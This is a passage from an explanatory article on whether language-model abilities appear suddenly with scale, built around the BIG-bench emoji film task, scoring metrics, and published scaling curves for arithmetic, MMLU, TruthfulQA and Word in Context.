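# Sudden capability jumps in language models: the emoji film task and the dispute over emergence

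## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In research on language models, an emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The term came into wide use in 2022, when researchers at Google, Stanford, Anthropic and elsewhere described tasks on which models scored little better than guessing until a much larger one did well. These tasks included adding three-digit numbers and naming a film from a row of emoji. Critics replied that many of the jumps result from how researchers score the answers, and that the models themselves improve gradually. The dispute matters because, if abilities can appear without warning, tests on a small model are a poor guide to what a larger one will do, including harmful things.

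### How the models work, and what "scale" means

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a string of tokens (a token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A chatbot produces all its text, whether a poem or a sum, by repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the string, and running the model again on the longer string. Greedy decoding means always choosing the most probable token.

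The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, a program feeds the model existing text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that comes next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, from 2022, has 540 billion.

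Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into this process. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a way to estimate it. Each parameter costs about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and the correction afterwards costs about twice as much as the prediction. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

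C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule is still in use, for instance in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey. For GPT-3, a training compute of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP works out at roughly 300 billion tokens.

"Scale" can mean either N or C. The choice usually matters little, because developers have tended to increase both together. It does matter for Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and its predecessor Gopher has 280 billion, but Chinchilla's developers trained it on four times as much data, so the two models used the same compute. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. A chart of performance against N therefore shows a smaller model beating a larger one, while a chart against C puts both at the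 same position on the horizontal axis.

Comparing many models on many tasks also required an easier method than the usual one, fine-tuning, which trains a model further on thousands of labelled examples of a task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, popularised few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples, typically between 10 and 100, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. The model's parameters don't change, so researchers can quickly test the same model, and smaller versions of it, on translation, trivia and arithmetic. Brown and colleagues ran eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, through the same tests and found that the scaling curves, which plot scores against scale, were relatively smooth on most tasks.

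### Smooth on average

The smoothest curves are those of the quantity that training itself reduces. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct token, averaged over tokens. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token (with natural logarithms); at a probability of one in twenty the loss is 3.0; certainty would bring it to zero. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, given enough data, the average loss L follows a power law:

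L(N) = (K / N)^0.076

where K is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84, wherever on the curve one starts. Similar laws held for the amount of data and for compute. These regularities are the scaling laws, and they let a developer train small models, draw a line and read off the loss of a model that does not yet exist.

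Kaplan and colleagues noted that the line cannot stay straight indefinitely, because text is not perfectly predictable and no model can reach zero loss. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore fitted a formula with a floor, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, in which E is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become. They concluded that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts behind that fit were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent, but showed that this barely changes the results. The regularity is therefore well established as an observation, but why cross-entropy should fall as a power law is still an open question, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

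### Abrupt on single tasks

A law about the average over all text is not a law about any one task, and some tasks do not follow it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, put the two facts side by side. They collected three cases from earlier work:

- In three-digit addition, GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters were right less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion model reached 8 per cent and the 175-billion model 80 per cent.
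- On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects on which guessing earns 25 per cent, Gopher models under 6 billion parameters stayed below 30 per cent, and the full model of 280 billion reached 60.
- In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved the given problem went from 6 to 13 per cent as the model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

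The rise from 6 to 13 per cent is modest next to the addition result, and it looks like a jump mainly because so little improvement came before it.

Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance to forecasting weather, where a single day is harder to foresee than the average of a season. One task is a tiny part of everything a model might have to predict, so performance on it can jump while overall performance still follows a smooth law. This does not explain why a jump happens on addition and not on some other task, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody knew.

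### The definition and its ancestry

The term "emergent abilities" and its standard definition come from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that on a scaling curve, performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above random. Better training data or a better model design can lower that threshold, so that a smaller model has the same ability.

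The idea is much older than language models. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one can therefore work upwards from those laws to the behaviour of large systems. He wrote that psychology is not applied biology and that biology is not applied chemistry. At each level, he argued, a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. Anderson explained this with a physical theory he called broken symmetry, in which a large collection of simple objects can lose a symmetry that the forces governing it have. Research on language models adopted his general idea but not the theory.

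Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, made the connection to AI in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). He used "emergence" for any qualitative change caused by an increase in quantity, and reserved "phase transition" for sharp changes. One of his sharp examples is uranium, which sustains a chain reaction only when the lump is large enough. One of his gradual examples is the specialisation of labour, since a growing town acquires bakers and lawyers over generations. He argued that machine learning had already been through several emergent shifts, including few-shot prompting, and that people who forecast by extending trends should expect those trends to break more often. His list was short, and he conceded that it probably suffered from selection bias.

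Wei and colleagues adapted their general notion of emergence from Steinhardt but did not keep his distinction between emergence and suddenness. They describe the qualitative change on their curves as a phase transition, so "emergent" in their usage also came to suggest "sudden". Their one-line definition requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so an ability that grows slowly from nothing over a thousandfold increase in scale also qualifies.

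### Sharpness and unpredictability

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), the best-known critique, separates the claim into two properties. Sharpness means the ability goes from absent to present almost at once as scale increases. Unpredictability means nobody could have foreseen the scale at which this happens.

Sharpness and unpredictability are separate properties, as two invented examples show. Suppose a laboratory tests four models on three-digit addition, each ten times the size of the one before, and they score 0, 0, 0 and 80 per cent. The jump is sharp, but the laboratory could have predicted it if it had noticed that models in other families begin to add correctly once their loss on ordinary text falls below a certain value, and had seen from the scaling law that the fourth model would get there. Now suppose that seven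 models score 0, 0, 0, 6, 13, 21 and 30 per cent. The rise is gradual, but someone who had only the first three scores could not have predicted where it would begin, or whether it would begin at all.

Evidence against sharpness therefore need not be evidence against unpredictability, or vice versa. Replotting the results of existing models so that a steep curve becomes gradual is an argument against sharpness. Refuting unpredictability requires a correct forecast made before the large model is tested. Wei and colleagues conflate the two when they infer, from the absence of an ability in small models, that extrapolating from those models could not have predicted it. This is true of extrapolating the score itself, because scores of zero give no sign of a later rise. But a forecast could still be made from some other quantity that was already changing across the small models.

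Sharpness is also an imperfect criterion because it depends on how closely the models are spaced in size. There is no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the jump in addition accuracy from 8 to 80 per cent spans a thirteenfold increase in size. Accuracy may rise suddenly or gradually within that gap.

### Five ways to score one answer

How steep a curve looks also depends on the metric plotted on the vertical axis. Five metrics recur in this literature, and a single sum shows how they differ. The question is 317 + 456, the correct answer is 773, and each digit is one token. Suppose the model gives the correct first digit a probability of 0.9 and the correct second digit 0.8. For the last digit, it gives 0.4 to the correct 3 and 0.5 to a 4, so under greedy decoding it writes 774.

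Exact match gives 1 if the output equals the target string and 0 otherwise. Token edit distance counts the tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. This answer is 1 token away from the target and an answer of 291 would be 3 away, but exact match gives both 0.

For the multiple-choice grade, the examiner offers options, say 773 and 774, and compares the probabilities the model gives them. Multiplying the digit probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288 for 773 and 0.36 for 774, or shares of 44 and 56 per cent. The grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so the model again earns 0. The Brier score also depends on how large the shares are. It is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which with two options comes to (1 − 0.44)², or 0.31.

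Cross-entropy loss requires only the probabilities the model assigns to the three correct digits, not answer options or a written answer. It is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, which here is 0.41. The same measure is used in the scaling laws, but there the average is taken over a huge body of ordinary text instead of the answer to one question.

A slightly better model might reverse the ranking of 3 and 4 for the last digit, assigning a probability of 0.5 to the 3 and 0.4 to the 4, with everything else unchanged.

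| Metric | Better when | Weaker model | Slightly better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | higher | 0 | 1 |
| Multiple-choice grade | higher | 0 | 1 |
| Token edit distance | lower | 1 | 0 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Cross-entropy loss | lower | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Exact match and the multiple-choice grade jump from zero to full credit, while the Brier score and the loss change only a little. Token edit distance also changes in whole steps on a single answer, but it gives partial credit, so its average over many questions can improve while hardly any answer is fully correct. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used differences like these to argue that metrics create the jumps.

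### BIG-bench

Much of the evidence on both sides comes from one collection of tests, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, or BIG-bench. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), Ethan Dyer and others at Google Research expected language models to have large effects but did not know what those would be, so they asked other researchers for difficult and varied tasks that would show the limits of the models. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports that 450 researchers contributed 204 tasks. (Wei and colleagues, who went through the collection by hand, counted 210.) The tasks include arithmetic, unscrambling words, transliterating the phonetic alphabet, finding English equivalents for Swahili proverbs and the emoji film task. Scores rose smoothly with scale on many tasks and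 did not rise at all on others. On about 5 per cent, some ten tasks, the organisers saw what they called breakthroughs. That figure does not estimate how often abilities in general appear suddenly, because the contributors chose tasks that were hard for the models of the day and the organisers were especially interested in abilities that would appear suddenly.

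## The emoji film task

In the emoji film task, one of the tests in BIG-bench, a language model must name the film described by a row of emoji. Quanta Magazine opened its 2023 article on emergent abilities with three answers to one such puzzle. The simplest models gave rambling answers, one of which began by describing "a movie about a man who is a man who is a man". Moderately complex models guessed *The Emoji Movie*, a 2017 film. The most complex model correctly answered *Finding Nemo* on its first attempt.

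Exact match gives these answers 0, 0 and 1, although the middle answer is better than the rambling one because it names a real film and has some connection with the prompt. Partial credit for matching words would not help, because *The Emoji Movie* shares no words with *Finding Nemo*. To find out whether the middling models were getting closer, researchers would have to look at the probability those models gave to the correct title.

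The article does not name the models or give their scores, and a single puzzle is weak evidence about average performance. Suppose three models of increasing size solve 5, 15 and 30 films in a test of 100, which is a gradual improvement. The two smaller models together solve at most 20, so there are at least ten films that only the largest solves. Any of these would make as good an anecdote as *Finding Nemo*, and so would most films in a test where the models solved 0, 0 and 90, which is a sudden jump.

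### A smaller model that did better

Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their scaling curves. They put the emoji film task among those on which every model scored near random until PaLM. They also list it among 14 tasks on which the middle-sized PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, scored above random while two larger models, GPT-3 and Google's earlier LaMDA, did not.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Emoji film task |
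|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | near random |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | near random |
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | above random |

Scale alone therefore does not explain this result. PaLM 62B has about a third of GPT-3's parameters and less than half of LaMDA's. Its advantage over GPT-3 is less surprising given that their training compute was within 8 per cent and PaLM 62B trained on 2.6 times as many tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, GPT-3 was too large for its data. This does not explain PaLM 62B's advantage over LaMDA, which had nearly twice the compute and almost as many tokens.

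Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training data may have been better, with more multilingual text and computer code than LaMDA's, and that differences in architecture may also have mattered, such as PaLM's splitting of numbers into single digits. They did not test these suggestions, because training a new model for every difference would cost too much. The suggestions cover all 14 tasks together and fit the emoji film task badly. Splitting numbers into digits can hardly help a model recognise a film, and it is not obvious why code would. The way each model breaks an emoji into tokens seems a more likely explanation, but it would also need an experiment to test it.

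GPT-3 and LaMDA probably had some knowledge of emoji, despite doing poorly on the film task. Wei and colleagues class another BIG-bench task, predicting an emotion from emoji, as smoothly improving. Ordinary text often pairs a crying face with sadness, but to get from a few sea creatures to *Finding Nemo*, a model has to combine several symbols, connect them with a plot and produce a particular name. Comparing the two tasks does not show which of these steps the models failed at.

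### The published scores

The labels "near random" and "above random" don't show how high a model scored, and PaLM 62B could have been labelled "above random" for a modest score. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) report some scores in *GLM-130B*, which introduces a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters and compares it with others on 24 BIG-bench tasks, including the emoji film task. They took the scores of GPT-3 and the largest PaLM from BIG-bench's public repository, and ran their own model with the benchmark's official code. The columns give the number of solved examples in the prompt.

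| Model | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | −10.00 | −2.49 | −1.24 |
| GLM-130B | 1.25 | 4.88 | 3.75 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 17.50 | 88.75 | no score found |

These "normalized" scores can be negative, unlike plain percentages, so zero presumably represents the score expected from guessing. Guessing gets a meaningful share of answers right only when there are options to choose from, which suggests that the scores come from a multiple-choice version of the task.

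None of these accounts gives the number of puzzles, which affects how much noise to expect in the scores. The task plausibly had 100 questions with five options each. Guessing would then earn 20 per cent, and each correct answer beyond that would add 1.25 points to the normalised score. Seven of the eight scores in the table are within 0.01 of a multiple of 1.25. But 160 questions with two options each would produce the same steps, so the scores cannot establish the number of questions.

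If the task had 100 questions with five options each, PaLM answered 91 correctly after one example and GPT-3 answered 18. A model that only guessed would typically score within 5 points of zero on the normalised scale. All three GLM-130B scores are in that range, as are GPT-3's scores with one or three examples. Like GPT-3 and LaMDA, GLM-130B has more than twice as many parameters as PaLM 62B but shows no clear ability on the task.

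The largest jump in the table came from adding one solved example to the prompt, which raised PaLM's score from 17.50 to 88.75 with no change in its parameters. PaLM would therefore have seemed weak at the task or close to mastering it, depending on whether the tester included an example. The same example raised GPT-3 only from below chance to about chance. The scores support a large difference between GPT-3 and the largest PaLM, at least when the prompt contains an example. But the table includes no smaller PaLM, so it does not show whether PaLM's ability rose suddenly or gradually with size.

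### How one answer flips

The answer to a film puzzle can flip between two similar models, just as the last digit of 317 + 456 did. Take four invented models of increasing size, and suppose that only two answers to the *Finding Nemo* puzzle have any real chance. The log-odds of the correct title are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of *The Emoji Movie*. If the log-odds are x, the probability of the correct title is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Let x rise by the same amount from each model to the next:

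| Invented model | Log-odds of *Finding Nemo* | Its probability | Answer under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −3 | 5% | *The Emoji Movie* |
| Second | −1 | 27% | *The Emoji Movie* |
| Third | +1 | 73% | *Finding Nemo* |
| Largest | +3 | 95% | *Finding Nemo* |

The answer changes only once, between the second model and the third. The rises from 5 to 27 per cent and from 73 to 95 per cent do not affect the output. If each model instead drew many answers at random according to the probabilities, the share of correct answers would follow the third column.

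This mechanism differs from the one that critics of emergence stress for arithmetic, where small errors compound over a long answer. A film title is short, and its first token nearly determines the rest. After "Finding", few continuations are plausible, though a model could still wrongly choose the sequel, *Finding Dory*. If the first token has a probability of 0.4 and the rest of the title 0.95, the whole title has a probability of 0.38, so nearly all the difficulty lies in the first token.

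### From one film to many

A flip on one film does not make a jump in the average. Each film has its own threshold, the scale at which its correct title overtakes the strongest wrong one. If no film flips back, then

score at scale s = (number of films with a threshold below s) / (number of films)

and the average is only as steep as the thresholds are close together. Suppose a test has 100 films and a laboratory has six models, the smallest of which solves none. If 20 films flip at each step up in size, the scores are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent, which is a straight line built entirely from sudden flips. If all 100 flip between the third model and the fourth, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100. Greedy decoding is at work in both cases, so it cannot be the whole explanation of a jump in a task average. One also has to explain why the films flip together.

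A shared obstacle would cause a sudden jump. A model that does not produce film titles, like the one that rambled about a man, fails every puzzle for the same reason, as does a model that always answers *The Emoji Movie*. Once the obstacle is gone, the model can solve every film for which it already had the right association, so many answers change at once. PaLM's jump after a single example fits this explanation, because one example can show what kind of answer the task requires but can hardly teach the plots of dozens of films. The explanation is still a conjecture, and testing it would require the probabilities for each film at each model size.

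Changing the format could also spread the flips out. Quanta Magazine reports that when Dyer and his colleagues posed the task as multiple choice, accuracy rose more gradually with the complexity of the model, but it gives no figures. This may be because a list of options removes some obstacles shared by all the films. The model no longer has to work out that it should produce a title, and it can't answer *The Emoji Movie* if that isn't on the list. The remaining difficulty depends on how tempting the wrong options are, which varies from film to film.

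That result is weaker evidence against emergence than a re-scoring of the same answers, because picking a title from a list is an easier task than recalling it. A model might learn to recognise titles gradually but to recall them suddenly, in which case each curve would accurately describe a different ability.

### Counting rare successes

If the probability of the correct title is already rising in small models, enough attempts should reveal the increase. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested this on the emoji film task in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), keeping exact match as the metric. They first had four small public models attempt a subset of the puzzles up to 10,000 times each, with randomly sampled answers, and found at least one correct answer for most puzzles.

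Hu and colleagues then trained their own models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, on a mixture of computer code and general text. The prompt contained four solved examples and asked for reasoning before the answer. For each puzzle, they sampled answers until one or two were correct or they reached a limit of around 100,000, then divided the number of correct answers by the number of attempts to get the success rate. They removed films whose titles are common words, such as *It*, because a model could produce those by accident.

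Their prediction starts from the scaling laws. The probability of a correct answer is e raised to minus its total loss, so if that loss falls towards zero as a power of the number of parameters N, the success rate P should follow

P = exp(−c / N^α)

where c and α are constants for the task. Taking logarithms twice gives log(−log P) = log c − α log N, a straight line when plotted against log N. Hu and colleagues fitted the line to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and extended it to the one with 2.4 billion. They predicted a success rate of 0.238 per cent, and the actual rate was 0.261. A more elaborate method, which fits a separate curve to each film and averages them, gave 0.311. On their other tasks the more elaborate method was the better one, with errors of under 3 per cent, so the emoji films were the hardest case for it.

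An ordinary test would have missed this, because a model with a success rate of 0.26 per cent that attempts 100 puzzles once each will usually get none right, and the scaling curve will be flat at zero. The same straight-line law fitted a task on understanding dates, which Wei and colleagues class as smoothly improving. The two tasks therefore looked alike in small models, although they look quite different at the scale of GPT-3 and PaLM.

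Such low success rates could come from guessing. A rate of 0.26 per cent is about one in 380, which a program could match by ignoring the emoji and naming one of 380 famous films at random, provided the answers were all among them. Small models may first learn to reply with the title of a popular film and only later to connect the title with the emoji. Removing titles like *It* does not rule this out, but a control could do so by swapping the emoji between puzzles and checking whether the success rate falls.

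The extrapolation is also short, covering a 1.6-fold increase in parameters, whereas PaLM 62B is about 26 times the size of the largest model in the experiment. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extend their predictions to models of 10 billion parameters or more. Their result makes it unlikely that the success rate on this task is exactly zero until models reach some large scale. It does not predict the scale at which accuracy becomes useful, so no one could have used it to predict PaLM's success.

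### Published answers and fresh puzzles

Emoji film puzzles were a popular game outside AI research. *The Great Emoji Movie Challenge*, from the data visualisation publication Nightingale, has 50 of them, with the answers at the bottom of the page, and describes a similar game that was spreading in the UK. Training text gathered from the web could easily contain pages like this, so a model might have seen the same emoji next to the same title, or at least enough similar puzzles to learn how the game works.

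Wei and colleagues describe few-shot tasks as "not explicitly included in pre-training", which means nobody deliberately trained the models on them. The models could still have seen them by accident, and the paper lists the relation between emergent tasks and similar training data as a subject for future research. It also cites work showing that larger models memorise more of their training text. If answers had leaked into that text, large models would probably benefit most, and scores could rise steeply with scale even if the models got no better at working out what emoji mean. Hu and colleagues' smooth curve does not rule this out, because memory can also improve smoothly.

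It is unclear whether leaked answers contributed to PaLM's score. GPT-3 dates from 2020, two years before BIG-bench was published, so it cannot have trained on the finished benchmark, though its training data may have included similar puzzles. The risk is greater for later models because the test is online. A high score on the original puzzles from a 2025 or 2026 model would be hard to interpret unless its developer had shown that the test was not in the training data.

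Exposure to similar puzzles is less of a problem than exposure to the answers. When Scientific American asked the science writer George Musser about critics who trace such abilities to the training data, he replied that a response can always be traced back to that data. He was interested in how models combine pieces of it in unusual ways. On this view, a model that learned the game from web pages would have a real ability if it then solved a new puzzle, but not if it had stored the answer.

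New puzzles are the obvious way to tell these apart. In Carlini's *emoji movies*, a small test he labels as being for fun, the model makes its own. It receives ten film titles, writes at most five emoji for each, and then has to recover the titles from the emoji. Knowing the answers to the BIG-bench puzzles is of little use here. But the test measures writing and reading together, so a failure could come from poorly chosen emoji, and a model could still write a clue by copying a well-known row of emoji from the web.

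Emoji tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure other skills. *EMODIS* (2025) tests whether a model uses context to interpret an ambiguous emoji. Each pair of questions uses the same sentence in two different contexts. A bomb emoji, for example, means shocking news in one and a weapon in the other. A model that ignores the context cannot get both right, which helps guard against guessing and memorised associations.

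Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used a task more like the film task in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*. They showed pictures of emoji sequences to models that accept images, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for the English expression or Chinese idiom that each sequence represents. The models did fairly well on common English expressions but had more trouble with the idioms, where an emoji may stand for a word that merely sounds like the name of the object shown. They recovered many of the idioms' individual characters but far fewer complete idioms, so an exact-match score would miss much of what they got right. These results are a poor guide to how a current model would do on the original task, because the models tested are no longer the newest and film titles rarely depend on puns of this kind.

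## Jumps in published scaling curves

The emoji film task is one entry in a long list that Wei and colleagues compiled, mostly from results other researchers had already published. The main evidence comes from five families of models, each a set of different sizes from one developer: GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Wei and colleagues plotted the models' scores on existing tests against training compute. On eight of these charts, the smaller models score about as well as guessing, while one or more of the largest score far better.

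This evidence is observational. Wei and colleagues had to work with whatever model sizes the developers had built, whereas researchers running an experiment on scale would hold the data and training method fixed, decide which sizes to train, and choose the tests in advance. For each ability, they give an "emergent scale", which is the size and training compute of the smallest model that scored above random. The threshold lies somewhere between that model and the next smaller one tested, so the emergent scale is only an upper limit.

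### Three-digit arithmetic

Wei and colleagues put the emergent scale of GPT-3 for three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. That model gets about 8 per cent of three-digit additions right. For four- and five-digit sums, they give the full GPT-3 as the emergent scale. Brown and colleagues measured its accuracy at 25 to 26 per cent on four digits and 9 to 10 per cent on five. These accuracies are low but still above random, because a guess at an arithmetic answer is almost never right.

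The ability does at least seem real. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in their test and found only 17. They found only 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. The model's mistakes included failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating answers rather than reproducing memorized ones.

The survey's arithmetic chart uses a BIG-bench task that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 first scored above zero at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA at 68 billion. Training compute doesn't fully explain the gap, because LaMDA with 29 billion parameters used as much as GPT-3 with 13 billion, yet only GPT-3 scored visibly above zero. A shortage of data may have held LaMDA back, since it trained on 132 billion tokens at that size, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3 and 292 billion for LaMDA with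 68 billion parameters. But the smallest GPT-3 models also trained on 300 billion tokens and could not add, so data can't be the full explanation either.

### MMLU

MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average. The largest model in each family, with 70 to 280 billion parameters, did far better. They found this striking because it could mean that a model must pass some threshold of scale before it can answer knowledge questions across many subjects, at least if it cannot look anything up.

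For both Gopher and Chinchilla, the rise was largest in the humanities and social sciences and smallest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This fits the idea that large models store more facts, although the survey did not test that explanation.

### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a common mistake. For example, the possible answers to a question about Austria's main language include "German" and "Austrian". The benchmark's creators chose questions to be hard for GPT-3, and no GPT-3 model in the survey's chart beats guessing. Gopher models of up to 7.1 billion parameters do no better, but the 280-billion-parameter model scores more than 20 points above guessing.

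The original Gopher results make this jump less clear. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that accuracy without solved examples improved from 1.4 to 7.1 billion parameters and again up to 280 billion, though the first improvement doesn't show that the 7.1-billion-parameter model beat guessing. Adding solved examples helped consistently only at 280 billion, and even with ten examples, the model of that size chose "Austrian". Wei and colleagues plotted results with solved examples, so part of their jump may reflect a growing ability to use examples rather than to avoid falsehoods.

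The earlier trend was downward rather than flat, as larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat human falsehoods. A later appendix to *TruthfulQA* (2021), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that performance improved with size again in Gopher and in models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These results are from the multiple-choice version. The benchmark was mainly meant to measure how often models write false statements, but checking written answers is expensive.

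BIG-bench also has a TruthfulQA task, and Wei and colleagues list it among the tasks where models beat guessing but scale makes no consistent difference. TruthfulQA is the weakest of the four cases because closely related tests show so many different trends.

### Word in Context

In the Word in Context task, a model must determine whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in a sentence about a river and one about a loan. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. With 32 solved examples in the prompt, the full GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the question, but none worked well.

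GPT-3 did reach about 55 per cent on the development set, a separate set of questions that researchers use while adjusting their methods. Wei and colleagues dismiss this result because it did not seem to come from scale and was not repeated on the test set. When given no solved examples, the seven smaller GPT-3 models all scored zero on the development set. Random guessing would get half the questions right, so those models probably failed to answer in the required form.

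Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suggested that the architecture might be the cause. GPT-3 processes each token using only the text up to that point, so it processes the first sentence without any information from the second. A bidirectional model can use the text on both sides. They also mentioned the training objective, since some models learn by restoring damaged text instead of predicting the next token. They proposed building a bidirectional model as large as GPT-3 as a promising next step.

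The suggestion was reasonable because BERT-Large, a bidirectional model with roughly 300 million parameters, had scored 69.6 per cent on Word in Context after fine-tuning. Chinchilla, which like GPT-3 processes text in one direction, later failed the task too, though it was trained with nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3.

Like GPT-3, PaLM processes text in one direction. Its 62-billion-parameter model, trained with slightly less compute than GPT-3, did not clearly beat guessing. Its 540-billion-parameter model, trained with nearly nine times as much compute as the smaller one, clearly beat guessing with a single solved example in the prompt. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison is fairly clean, and it shows that a model can do the task without the architectural change that Brown and colleagues had proposed.

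They may still have been partly right. A bidirectional model might have succeeded at a much smaller scale, as BERT-Large did, although fine-tuning gave BERT-Large an advantage GPT-3 and PaLM lacked. PaLM's result rules out only the stronger claim that a one-directional model cannot do the task when prompted. It is also just one score from one model, so it can't show how suddenly the ability appeared.

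The case does show that a flat curve is little help in predicting how larger models will perform. Before PaLM, the flat scores on Word in Context could have meant that the task needed a different kind of model or only a larger one of the same kind, and researchers could not tell which from the scores alone.

### Sorting BIG-bench by hand

Four cases can't show how common such jumps are. Wei and colleagues therefore went through all 210 BIG-bench tasks they had counted and sorted them by the shape of their scaling curves. They admitted that "near random", on which their definition of emergence depends, is a matter of judgement, and said that any fixed numerical rule would have the same subjectivity built into it. Two of them worked through the tasks together and labelled a task emergent only if both were confident. The appendix lists their verdicts, which come to these totals:

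| Shape of the curve | Tasks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly improving | 58 | 28% |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| Flat, with no model above random | 45 | 21% |
| Other | 40 | 19% |

The last group includes 27 tasks on which models did better than guessing but scale made no consistent difference, and five on which larger models did worse. Four of those five test for social bias. The other tasks in the group had too few questions, incomplete results or some other problem.

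A task's place in the table can change when someone trains a larger model. Without PaLM, 87 tasks would have counted as flat, including the 42 now in the third row. Some of the remaining 45 may also improve with larger models, and Wei and colleagues call such tasks "prime candidates for future emergence". But scale does not always explain the improvement, as PaLM 62B's success on the emoji film task showed.

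The wording of a task matters as well. Arithmetic tasks appear in every row of the table. Several versions of "simple arithmetic" improve smoothly, "modified arithmetic" emerges with GPT-3 or LaMDA, "elementary math qa" emerges with PaLM, and "multistep arithmetic" is flat. A task called just "arithmetic" is in the last row because it emerged at about 1 billion parameters, too early for either of the emergent groups. Saying that arithmetic is emergent therefore means very little without specifying the problems and the format.

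### Five per cent or 32 per cent

The two emergent groups together contain 67 tasks, or 32 per cent of the benchmark. According to Quanta Magazine, the benchmark's organisers reported breakthroughs on only about 5 per cent of its tasks.

The two counts probably differ mainly because they include different kinds of task. Quanta Magazine describes the organisers' breakthroughs as "rapid, dramatic jumps" at some threshold scale. The survey also counts tasks on which scores climb steadily after rising above chance, and few people would call those breakthroughs.

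The choice of models may also have affected the result. If the organisers' figure leaves out PaLM, it is fairer to compare it with the 25 tasks (12 per cent) that emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA. That is still more than twice the organisers' share.

The shorter list includes a task that the longer one leaves out. The organisers gave each task a numerical score for "breakthroughness", which is high when performance jumps at a certain scale. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) names three tasks with high scores: detecting figures of speech, modified arithmetic and identifying chemical elements. Wei and colleagues, whose list relies on the judgement of two human readers, class the first two as emergent but put the third among the tasks that improve smoothly.

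Each percentage therefore depends on the cutoff used in its paper, and the 32 per cent is not the share of tasks on which performance jumped.

### No type of task stood out

Wei and colleagues checked whether emergence was confined to one kind of task, such as those that need several steps of reasoning, which would tell developers where to expect surprises. For each keyword that contributors had attached to their tasks, they calculated the share of tasks that were emergent, leaving out keywords with fewer than five tasks.

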